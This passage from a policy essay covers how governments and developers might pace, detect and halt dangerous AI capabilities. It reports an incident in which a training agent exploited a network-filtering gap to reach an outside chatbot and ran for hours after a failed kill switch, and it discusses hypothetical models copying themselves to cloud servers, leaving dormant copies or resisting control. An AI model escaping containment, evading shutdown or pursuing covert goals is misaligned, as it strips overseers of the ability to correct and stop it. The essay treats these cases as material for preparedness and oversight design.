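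In one numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start, a disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half the sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The faster technology deserves more caution because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities, while a short delay gives up relatively little of its long-run benefit. This result depends on the damage in a disaster being larger than the benefits. If the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

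Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the harm. A tax that differs by sector can correct this. A single tax cannot if the uses most dangerous to others are also the safest for the firms themselves, because the firms in those sectors will still adopt first. In that case, banning the most dangerous uses until a set date can help.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many people use the technology. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators instead learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better, because they learn nothing by waiting. Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Outside testers found Fable 5's jailbreak within days of its release, and AISI learned more about existing models by giving them larger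 token budgets.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. The rule with the best worst-case outcome is then a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The cap also gives people time to build defences. For a capability nobody was seeking, this matters more than the passage of time alone. On Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, six months without a disaster would lower the estimated risk only from 20% to 19.6%, but software companies could repair many flaws in that time.

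Delay has limited effect unless someone uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that must keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind its normal schedule. In Gan's scenario, the developer has at most 30 months and would need at least 17 of them to do enough safety research, even if it used all its computing power for that research. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet both requirements. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan's figures depend on other people's judgments about the risk, so his calculation is more useful for showing what a regulator would have to know than for setting a schedule.

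### Do the assumptions fit unsought capabilities?

A developer that did not seek a capability may not learn of its harm either. The limit is still useful, because it helps most when the developer learns nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the rule's guarantee also holds when the developer chooses how much to spend on learning about the harm.

Deciding where to set the limit is a harder problem. The rule protects a regulator that doesn't know what the developer will learn, but not one that misjudges the danger. In the illustration, suppose the regulator believes the technology is 80% likely to be safe when a well-informed person would say 60%. Its limit of four units would then yield −3.2, compared with +0.4 for stopping after one unit and −32 for having no limit. If the right probability were 95%, the limit would yield 6.6, less than half of the 13.5 available without it. A regulator has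 hardly any basis for choosing between these probabilities when nobody has imagined the capability.

Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave society exposed. There have already been mistakes, or near misses, from acting too early. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued development did no significant harm and taught people a great deal.

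The model also assumes that a technology is either beneficial or harmful. Mythos Preview was both, because its hacking skill was dual use. It makes more sense to limit who has such a technology than to limit how good it can become. The model further assumes that nobody can reverse a step, which is true of published weights but not of a closed AI model.

### What would the regulator limit?

Unlike the illustration, real AI development has no unit that anyone can count. The usual substitute is training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so a company cannot easily hide them, and officials can estimate the total compute before training ends. The EU's compute threshold triggers duties for the developer but does not stop it.

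Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Post-training can improve a model a great deal and may add little to the total compute. Training methods also improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a limit fixed today would allow a model that would take eight times the limit to train with today's methods. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same abilities, and companies would object each time.

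A compute limit might have delayed a model as large as Mythos Preview. But nobody knew beforehand how large a model had to be to write exploits well, and a limit low enough to prevent the attacks would also have prevented the repairs.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead aims for governments to influence when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. Gan sets out what officials would have to observe under the group's proposals. One proposal would set minimum shares of a company's computing power for certain uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would cap the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company. The table compares these proposals with simpler limits.

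| What the regulator limits | What it must observe | How a dangerous capability could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of each training run | Better methods, or improvements after training |
| Compute for capability research | What each computing job is for | The company labels capability research as safety research |
| Assessed risk | The risk itself, through outside assessors | No assessor thinks of testing for it |
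| Number of users | Accounts and partner organisations | Theft of the weights, or harm inside the company |
| Publication of weights | Whether the developer has published them | Theft of the weights, or a jailbreak of a closed model |

Training compute is a better basis for choosing which models to examine than for deciding when a developer must stop. It is better to cap the number of users, because officials can count them and the danger usually grows with their number. A regulator could at first let a few dozen organisations use a closed model, then raise the number whenever tests checked by its own staff find no serious new danger. It should also set a date for each review, so that an overcautious limit doesn't last just because nobody revisits it. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to apply any such limit before publication.

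## How can a state prepare for a capability it cannot name?

A regulator can limit how many people use a model even if it doesn't yet know what the model can do. But if a danger appears anyway, officials will need trained staff, equipment and authority. They can rarely get these in the middle of a crisis, so they have to arrange them before anyone has identified the dangerous capability.

Governments usually list possible dangers, rank them by likelihood and harm, and prepare for those at the top. Defence and homeland security planners also use capability-based planning, in which they ask what a government would have to be able to do across many different crises and build those response capabilities first. The ability to cut off a rogue model's computing power is one example.

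### The trouble with ranking risks

Ranking dangers works when people can estimate likelihood reasonably well, as they can for river floods. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would kill 1,000 people, an average of ten deaths a year. Experts agree that a second danger would kill a million people, but put its yearly chance anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Its average toll is then between 10 and 10,000 deaths a year, so it may deserve the same effort as the first or up to a thousand times as much.

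A government can also expect roughly the right danger and still prepare badly. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use Britain as an example. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was Covid-19, and British plans had not allowed for people spreading it without symptoms. Telling people to stay home when they feel ill does little to stop an infection that people who feel well also spread.

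Mengesha and colleagues say this made the response ineffective. That is probably too simple, since a government can also respond badly to a disease it predicted. But some preparations carry over to a new disease better than others. Influenza drugs do little against a coronavirus, whereas laboratories that can run many tests are useful against both.

The assessment behind Britain's risk register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. It also cannot include a capability that nobody has imagined. The register treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible cause of a sudden crisis. Still, officials can use a ranking of risks to decide where not to spend money, and capability-based planning needs another way to do that.

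### From scenarios to response capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose the following method.

1. Planners choose broad classes of threat. The team chose four: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.
2. For each class, planners pick three questions with two possible answers, called axes. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and they look for a scenario to fit each one. If several fit, they take the more severe.
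3. They list response capabilities, each made up of a function and a target. For example, "contain" is a function and "computing power" is a target.
4. They rate each capability against each scenario. Three yes-or-no gates ask whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Two three-point scales then measure how much it would help and how much its use would harm others.
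5. The government chooses a decision rule, which turns the ratings into priorities.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many people have the capability | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone did or did not intend the outcome | The user is or is not authorised | AI acts alone or with human approval |
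| Biological threats | Someone did or did not intend the outcome | The user is or is not authorised | Few or many people have the capability |
| Cyberattacks | Someone did or did not intend the outcome | Few or many people have the capability | AI acts alone or with human approval |

The axes stop planners from repeatedly imagining the same crisis. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards terrorism. In three of the four AI classes, half the combinations concern outcomes that nobody intended. Another team would choose different axes and find different gaps, but readers can see which axes were chosen and dispute them.

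The team's matrix covers 65 capabilities and 28 of the full 32 scenarios, which makes 1,820 pairs to rate. The researchers had time for only 13 of the capabilities. They rated each at most twice, without a panel of outside experts. They therefore hold the results "lightly" and present them mainly to show what the method can do.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm to others |
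| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly and the response would fail without it |
| Worst case | It meets the "no substitute" test and the scenario threatens human existence |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm to others |

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost all of these rules. If a larger study confirms this, a government could start such coordination before deciding which risks it most wants to avoid.

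However, the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five, whatever their other conditions, count a capability as effective if it helps at least partly. Coordination can meet that standard in many kinds of crisis without deciding the outcome of any. Under the "decisive only" rule, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model counted in 32%, the highest share. A government that followed only the general ranking might coordinate its institutions well but have no means of stopping a model.

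In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, the response needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. To reach 90% overall, each would need to work about 99% of the time. A partial response may still give the government more time, so one failure need not be disastrous. But governments have good reason to rehearse the whole response together, because a weakness in any part can undermine it.

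The study also compared what governments would need with what they could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, probably because health and cybersecurity agencies already exist. Even so, a health agency would need about a year at best to obtain a new vaccine.

### Working through one scenario

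Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself from its developer's computers to servers rented from a cloud company. Planners can work out what would happen if this occurred today without knowing how likely it is.

Officials would first ask who would notice an AI system's escape. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception and the system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Most of these signs would appear in the developer's own records, while the cloud company would see only a customer running an unusual job. Officials would therefore probably learn of the escape by telephone, perhaps through the hotline that Wasil and colleagues propose.

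In the United States, CISA protects civilian networks, CAISI knows how to test models, and the NSA understands foreign attackers. If the government has not chosen a lead agency, officials may spend the first hours of a crisis deciding who is in charge. Mengesha and colleagues found no British body responsible for working out which AI response capabilities the government needs across its departments. They recommend assigning a lead institution for each class of crisis beforehand, which costs very little.

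The lead institution would need the power to make the cloud company suspend the account and preserve the evidence, and to make the developer explain how to recognise a copy. The export letter that Commerce used in June would be poorly suited to a copy running in an American data centre on an American customer's account.

Planners can then rate a single capability, here the power to cut off computing power. The answers below are illustrative.

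| What planners ask | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes, once a copy is running outside the developer's control |
| Could the government improvise it? | Probably not, without contacts at cloud companies and a clear legal power |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes, unless every cloud company acts voluntarily |
| How much would it help? | A great deal against one copy, less against hundreds |
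| How much would it harm others? | Little if one account closes, a lot if a whole data centre does |

The answers depend on timing. Mengesha and colleagues ask raters to divide a scenario into points in time and find the earliest one at which a well-meaning government would both know it should act and be able to reach the target. In this scenario, acting early means suspending one account on uncertain evidence, while acting late may mean shutting down equipment that hospitals use.

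Officials also need a plan for ending the emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices. If officials restore normal service before finding them, the crisis could start again.

### If-then commitments

Some decisions can be made long before a crisis. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure once a model crosses a specific capability threshold. For example, a company might promise to strengthen the security around its weights once a model can give substantial help with a biological weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a policy Anthropic published in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later set out the general form, argued that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive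 can still agree on what to do if it does. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025.

The main objection is that people also disagree about where the threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably check them. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to treat an unclear result as a pass.

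Chance alone can cause a dispute. Suppose the threshold is three successes in ten attempts at a simulated attack. A model that succeeds 20% of the time in the long run will meet it in about a third of tests, while one that succeeds 40% of the time will miss it in about a sixth. If testers instead require 30 successes in 100 attempts, each error will occur less than 2% of the time. More attempts can therefore settle whether a model meets the threshold, but not whether 30% was the right figure or the simulation was realistic.

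A company can avoid some of these arguments by taking precautions whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out a dangerous level of capability. This rule is sensible when the precaution imposes little burden, but it is harder to keep when the precaution is a long pause, because a company that stops alone may lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic cited this collective action problem in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It now makes any slowdown conditional on what its rivals verifiably do.

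Capabilities that nobody sought pose a more basic problem, because nobody can write a threshold for something they have not imagined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps a little by asking developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when they might pass it. Developers could also adopt triggers that don't depend on a particular skill, such as a score on any test far above the company's own forecast, or a staff report of a dangerous ability that no existing threshold covers. Either could start a short review, as Anthropic's early impressions of Mythos Preview did.

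Governments need their own commitments, because a threshold set by a developer triggers action only by that developer. A state might promise that a named official will call the main infrastructure companies within a day after its testers confirm a dangerous capability. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended that the US government adopt such triggers and create a permanent AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers.

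### Stops arranged in advance

A pre-arranged stop is a halt whose trigger, method and responsible person are settled in advance. Gruetzemacher compares this to the circuit breakers that suspend trading on a stock exchange when prices fall sharply. He thinks circuit breakers suit accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, because breaking the connection ends the problem. An AI system that deliberately resists control would adapt to each measure, so officials would need a planned series of stronger steps, up to shutting down networks or power supplies. Those steps would do serious damage, and someone senior would have to authorise them each time.

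An automatic shutdown can fail, as one did at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. During an information-search training task, an agent found a gap in its network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, so the agent kept going until an employee ended the job by hand about two and a half hours later.

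OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It would resume only after it had confirmed its repairs and finished further attempts to break them. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than continue training the model involved.

In November OpenAI described a new halt system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, a central "Control Room" manages research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. The delay arises because those computers briefly store their permission to continue, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If the Control Room itself fails, frontier models in research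 stop producing output.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes, and most of the remaining delay came after a person had seen the alert. The new system would have helped greatly with the last part, but only if that person had known they could stop the run and been willing to. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had set a target of issuing alerts within 30 minutes. The September alert met that target, but the model kept running for hours. A better target would cover the whole time from the first forbidden action to the halt.

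Stopping training only when an alarm goes off also misses dangers that nobody is monitoring for. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. A full safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and OpenAI regards this as a goal it has not yet reached. If developers had to produce the safety documents, training would stop at set points unless someone could justify continuing, so nobody would have to name the danger first. But the developer would still write the justification, and could overlook the same things in it that it overlooked in its tests.

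All of these measures involve a company stopping something on its own computers. They cannot recall a stolen copy or an open-weight model, and a government can use them only if it can reach the right person. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) propose that governments agree procedures with data centre operators and AI companies for pausing particular research jobs. They want the procedures agreed in advance because AI that speeds up its own development could progress faster than ordinary policymaking. They also warn that a badly designed power to pause research could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

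### Emergency plans in China, the United States and Britain

China has gone further than the other two in naming AI in its national emergency plans. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Officials have used this system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

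Officials who have handled a flood will already know this procedure, which should save time in an AI crisis. Early in 2026, Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators soon restricted it in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, and the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete important data. This is some evidence that China can act quickly in organisations the state controls, but the incident was far smaller than the catastrophes in its plans.

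China's system is less developed for dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues note that the country's AI rules mainly address content and ordinary security, and that its framework covering weapons and loss of control is not binding. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release, yet a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of 13 developers had published results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues recommend making dangerous-capability tests and if-then commitments compulsory. Their proposals mostly concern prevention and warning, and deal less with what officials should do once a crisis begins.

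| | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of AI in emergency planning | In the national plan since 2025 | Absent from the National Preparedness Report when Wasil and colleagues examined it in 2024 | A chronic risk in the national register |
| General method | Four phases for every kind of emergency | Capabilities derived from 15 scenarios in the 2000s | A 2026 assessment of all 23 national response capabilities |
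| Main gap for AI | Few binding rules on dangerous capabilities | Responsibilities spread across agencies | No named owner for AI response capabilities |

Britain's assessment is the closest to what Mengesha and colleagues want, because it examines what the government can do as well as what might go wrong. In 2026 it also included, for the first time, a "red team" to challenge its findings. However, it lacks a set of AI scenarios.

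Much of the detailed American work comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to help secure model weights and calls for stronger safety cultures. Its protocols cover detection, escalation and containment, including action by cloud companies against a model that is copying itself. Plans like this are much more detailed than a national list of capabilities, but they cover only one class of threat. An official facing an unexpected biological capability would find little in them beyond general advice on coordination.

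### What exercises have shown

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a massive cyberattack on the United States. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers in a two-hour session with no preparation. In the first half, they did not know who was responsible for the attack. In the second half, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's computer systems.

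The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI agent, so a plan that begins by identifying the threat would have been little use in the first half. They needed a way to analyse AI systems quickly, and many thought this would depend on private companies because most of the experts work there. They also wanted secure communications and backup systems for essential services, and a ready plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. They said the United States had neither worked out such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

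The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of how well they would perform. RAND wrote a scenario in which the agents had already spread very widely, so players were likely to find existing means inadequate. Four short sessions also cannot show whether practice improves a real response. But the need to act before knowing the cause came up in every version of the problem, and it would also apply to a capability nobody had sought.

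### Can readiness become an empty checklist?

A state can easily claim general readiness, because "institutional mobilisation" can mean almost anything. The American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s continued to shape the official list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Companies can similarly make voluntary promises without keeping them. Twenty companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so.

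Mengesha and colleagues' method does not prevent this by itself. It identifies what a government should be able to do, but not whether a particular government can do it or when to pay for it. They recommend reviewing the scenarios whenever agreed warning signs appear, and checking the working relationships with developers, suppliers and allied regulators before a response has to depend on them.

A government should count one of its emergency capabilities as ready only if someone has recently used it under realistic conditions. To test whether it can contact AI developers, for example, it could call one at night without notice, ask it to halt a harmless test job, and time how long the output takes to stop. Officials could vary the emergency between drills and sometimes use one for which no plan exists, such as a model that suddenly becomes good at something no agency monitors. The results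 should go to someone outside the office that ran the drill, since that office has a reason to report success.

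## Which institution should hold the power to act?

A government can rehearse an emergency call to an AI company, but the official who makes the call needs the authority to give an order. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary had that authority, mainly because export law was the fastest option available. Proposals to replace this arrangement differ over who should decide, on what evidence, how quickly, and where a company can appeal.

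Suppose at 4 p.m. on a Friday, a company tells the government about an unreleased AI model. The company trained it to plan laboratory experiments, but staff have found it can help a novice get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Two hundred employees already use the model, and the company plans to release it in three weeks.

Officials would need to confirm the finding, warn the DNA suppliers and decide whether the release can go ahead. Their most urgent job would be to make sure that the company limits internal use and protects the weights, because a thief or a malicious employee could act over the weekend. A power that applies only to releases would not help them do this.

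### Security agencies

The NSA already decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409, so Congress could give it, or a similar agency, the power to restrict them. Security agencies have secure buildings, staff on duty at weekends, and intelligence about who might want such a model. An agency like this could probably reach a decision the same night a dangerous capability was discovered, although the NSA would need help from biologists.

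Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that these agencies tend towards secrecy and centralised control, struggle to adapt to technology that companies develop, and have little experience of regulating at home. Secrecy would be a particular problem in the Friday example. The DNA suppliers need the details of the finding to correct their screening, so classifying it could delay the best defence. Withholding evidence from the developer's lawyers would also make it hard for the developer to appeal.

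Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect political leaders to turn to security agencies in a crisis if civilian agencies cannot cope. They think a ban on American open-weight models would be an easy next step, perhaps after secret tests that neither the industry nor the public could challenge.

### Voluntary review by CAISI

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, two writers on AI policy, argue that reviews of a model's hacking skills should at first be voluntary and run by CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre. Leicht and Phillips-Robins agree, because CAISI has more AI expertise than any other part of the government and the best chance of keeping developers cooperative. On the Friday, CAISI's staff could arrange tests with the company and call in biologists from other agencies. The company reported the problem itself, so it would probably agree to restrict the model.

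But CAISI could not force the company to do so. If executives decided on Sunday that the danger was exaggerated and that a competitor was about to launch, CAISI could only refer the matter to someone with more power, which in practice might mean another export letter. A company that gave in to informal pressure would have no formal decision to appeal.

A body that relies on voluntary cooperation is also vulnerable to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. CAISI needs companies to keep sending it models, so it has a reason to avoid findings that embarrass them.

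### A new agency with graded remedies

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with purpose-built emergency powers, protection against capture, and enough money and staff. All developers would face the same process, and allied countries could eventually recognise each other's reviews. The agency could choose remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down. The table shows how such a law might work in the Friday example, with illustrative time limits.

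| When | What the agency could order | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Friday evening | Restrict the model to named staff for 72 hours and secure the weights | A credible report |
| Monday | Extend the restriction for two weeks | Its own testers have repeated the finding |
| Before the planned release | Delay the release, or allow it with the dangerous requests blocked | A written comparison with what existing tools can do |
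| At any later time | Withdraw the model | Proof that milder measures have failed |

The company could appeal to an independent panel within two days, but the restriction would stay in force until the panel decided.

Short time limits matter because even good reviewers will often stop harmless models. Suppose the government reviews 40 models a year, two of which have an unexpected dangerous skill, and the reviewers' first judgment is right 90% of the time. On average, they will stop 1.8 of the two dangerous models and 3.8 of the 38 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of their orders will be mistakes. Developers will lose about 11 days a year in total to these mistakes if each order lasts three days, and about 68 if each lasts 18 days, as the June shutdown did.

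The main weakness is that the agency does not exist. It would have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts, many of whom would come from those companies and might hope to return. Rasser answers that the present system is worse, because in June a private company's unvalidated claim determined what the government did. He calls this "the very definition of capture". That stretches the term, since capture normally means lasting favouritism towards an industry, whereas here the government acted against Anthropic on a tip from one of Anthropic's investors. But he is right that officials who cannot check a claim have to rely on whoever makes it.

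### Approval before release

Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for AI models to go through something like the approval process for medicines. A developer would have to prove that a model was safe before releasing it.

Requiring approval before release helps with capabilities that nobody has imagined, because the company cannot release the model unless an official acts. In the Friday example, the model would stay off the market even if nobody in the government answered the telephone. The 200 employees could still use it unless the law also required approval for internal use.

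Proof of safety is much harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a drug. A drug company tests whether its product treats a particular disease and records the side effects. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the regulator would have to either accept the weak evidence of a test that found no dangerous capabilities or approve very few models.

Approval could also take too long. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, and on priority drugs within six. Since open-weight models may catch up in cybersecurity within four to seven months, a ten-month review could keep a model from defenders until attackers had one just as good. A rejected developer could appeal within the agency and then in court, but it might hesitate to sue because the same agency would review its next model.

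Large companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released. The company may well be sincere, and the rule would apply to its own models too, but a start-up would find a long delay much harder to survive.

### Resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The short document lists no author or sponsor, which makes it hard to judge whose interests it serves.

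The document first proposes a common hazard scale, in which NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require certain safeguards, as biosafety levels do in laboratories. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Examiners would have full access to models and facilities but deal only with national security. Defence contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

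In the Friday example, a resident examiner might hear about the new skill on Wednesday from the people who found it, and could check in person that the other employees had lost access. The hazard scale would also cover biological weapons. But the document does not give examiners the power to stop a model, and it includes no deadline for a decision or process for appeal. An examiner who learned of the danger on Wednesday might still have to find an official with that power on Friday.

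*The Frontier Scenario*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents a similar plan that fills some of these gaps. It describes a fictional company under a fictional law. The law covers only developers above set levels of spending and computing power, so it could miss a dangerous capability in a smaller model.

1. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works permanently at the company.
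2. The company gives 45 days' notice before it starts using a new model internally.
3. Specialists from a national laboratory have 30 days to test the model without its safeguards, using tests the company has never seen.
4. They find that its hacking skill crosses a threshold that the company's own tests had placed it just below.
5. The lead examiner sends the company a letter, and it has seven days to answer with a plan. Internal use stops in the meantime, because the company's published safety rules require it.

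The law in the story also allows an emergency order against imminent and severe harm that existing standards did not anticipate, but the government doesn't need to use it. In the Friday example it probably would, because the 30 days of tests would already have ended without finding the skill. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that any procedure for pausing a model must be fair and clearly defined. Its story shows how the parts fit together, but it is not evidence that they would work, because the organization also decided how the company would behave.

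Examiners who spend years beside a company's staff may come to see things as the company does. They may also find a problem but not push the company to fix it. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, found that supervisors had identified serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The separate team from the national laboratory is a sensible protection because its members test every company's models and can tell when one developer's results look unusual.

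### State ownership

More radically, the government could own the leading developers or direct their work. The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted and defended a government-led AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that start-ups could not protect their models from foreign intelligence services and that such a powerful technology needed a proper chain of command. He expected the project to resemble defence contracting more than the seizure of companies.

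On the Friday, the head of a state project could cut off access within minutes, because they would know the model fully and would not need a legal argument. But there might be no appeal outside the government, and the government might want the dangerous capability for itself. When Gerhard Schrader reported the nerve agent tabun, the German army built a factory to make it. No treaty bans a state from keeping an AI model that is good at hacking, although one does ban biological weapons.

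Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought make the best case against centralisation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They argue that merging Western AGI projects would put too much power in a few hands, with uncertain benefits for security. Competition also lets companies check one another's work. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak because they were outside Anthropic and could test its model. A single secret project might have no outside testers.

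### How the designs compare

| Design | Who decides | Evidence | Time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | Head of the agency | Its own tests and secret intelligence | Hours | Weak, if the evidence stays secret |
| Voluntary review | The developer, with CAISI's advice | Tests that the developer agrees to | Days to weeks | No formal order to appeal against |
| New statutory agency | Head of the agency | A credible report for a short pause, repeated tests for a longer one | Hours for a pause, days for a fuller decision | Independent panel, then the courts |
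| Approval before release | The licensing agency | The developer's proof of safety | Months | Within the agency, then the courts |
| Resident examiners | Not specified in the November document | Full access to the company | Immediate knowledge, but no deadline for a decision | None specified |
| State ownership | Head of the project, or the president | Everything the project knows | Minutes to hours | Probably none outside the government |

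A statutory agency with a short emergency power fits the Friday example best, because it can act that evening and must justify its decision soon afterwards. It would work better with examiners to give it early notice and CAISI's staff to run its tests. Security agencies could advise it on foreign threats without making the decision. But the agency would be vulnerable to political pressure, and none of these arrangements would be ready quickly.

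### The case for restraint

A legislature that acts early may aim at the wrong danger. After Mythos Preview, officials designed tests for hacking. Congress might have filled an agency created that month with cybersecurity experts, who would be little help on the Friday. Laws can also become entrenched, as cars did in Collingridge's example.

Regulators may not have the tools they need either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because its most important requirements depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The proposal devotes single sentences to work that would take several years. If a law demands audits before anyone knows how to carry them out, companies may pay for certificates that mean very little.

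Delay also harms people, because a model withheld for a month cannot help a hospital repair its software or a laboratory develop a drug during that time. The White House has warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The most serious objection is that officials could abuse the power for political ends. An official who can block models could punish a company for refusing a military contract, or for its chatbot's answers about an election. In June there was at least some doubt whether export law allowed what the government did. A new law would remove much of that doubt and give the power to every later administration, whatever its motives. Leicht and Phillips-Robins already suspect that getting through the government's process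 depends at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety.

Companies can also shape the rules to suit themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic drafted a bill that would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. The bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. California's law defines catastrophic risk in much the same way, so those thresholds do not necessarily favour the industry. Still, a company that writes the first draft of a law has a good chance of choosing which questions lawmakers debate.

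Some sceptics would accept a federal law if it overrode state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only on that condition. He considers a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating.

### Do governments without institutions overreact?

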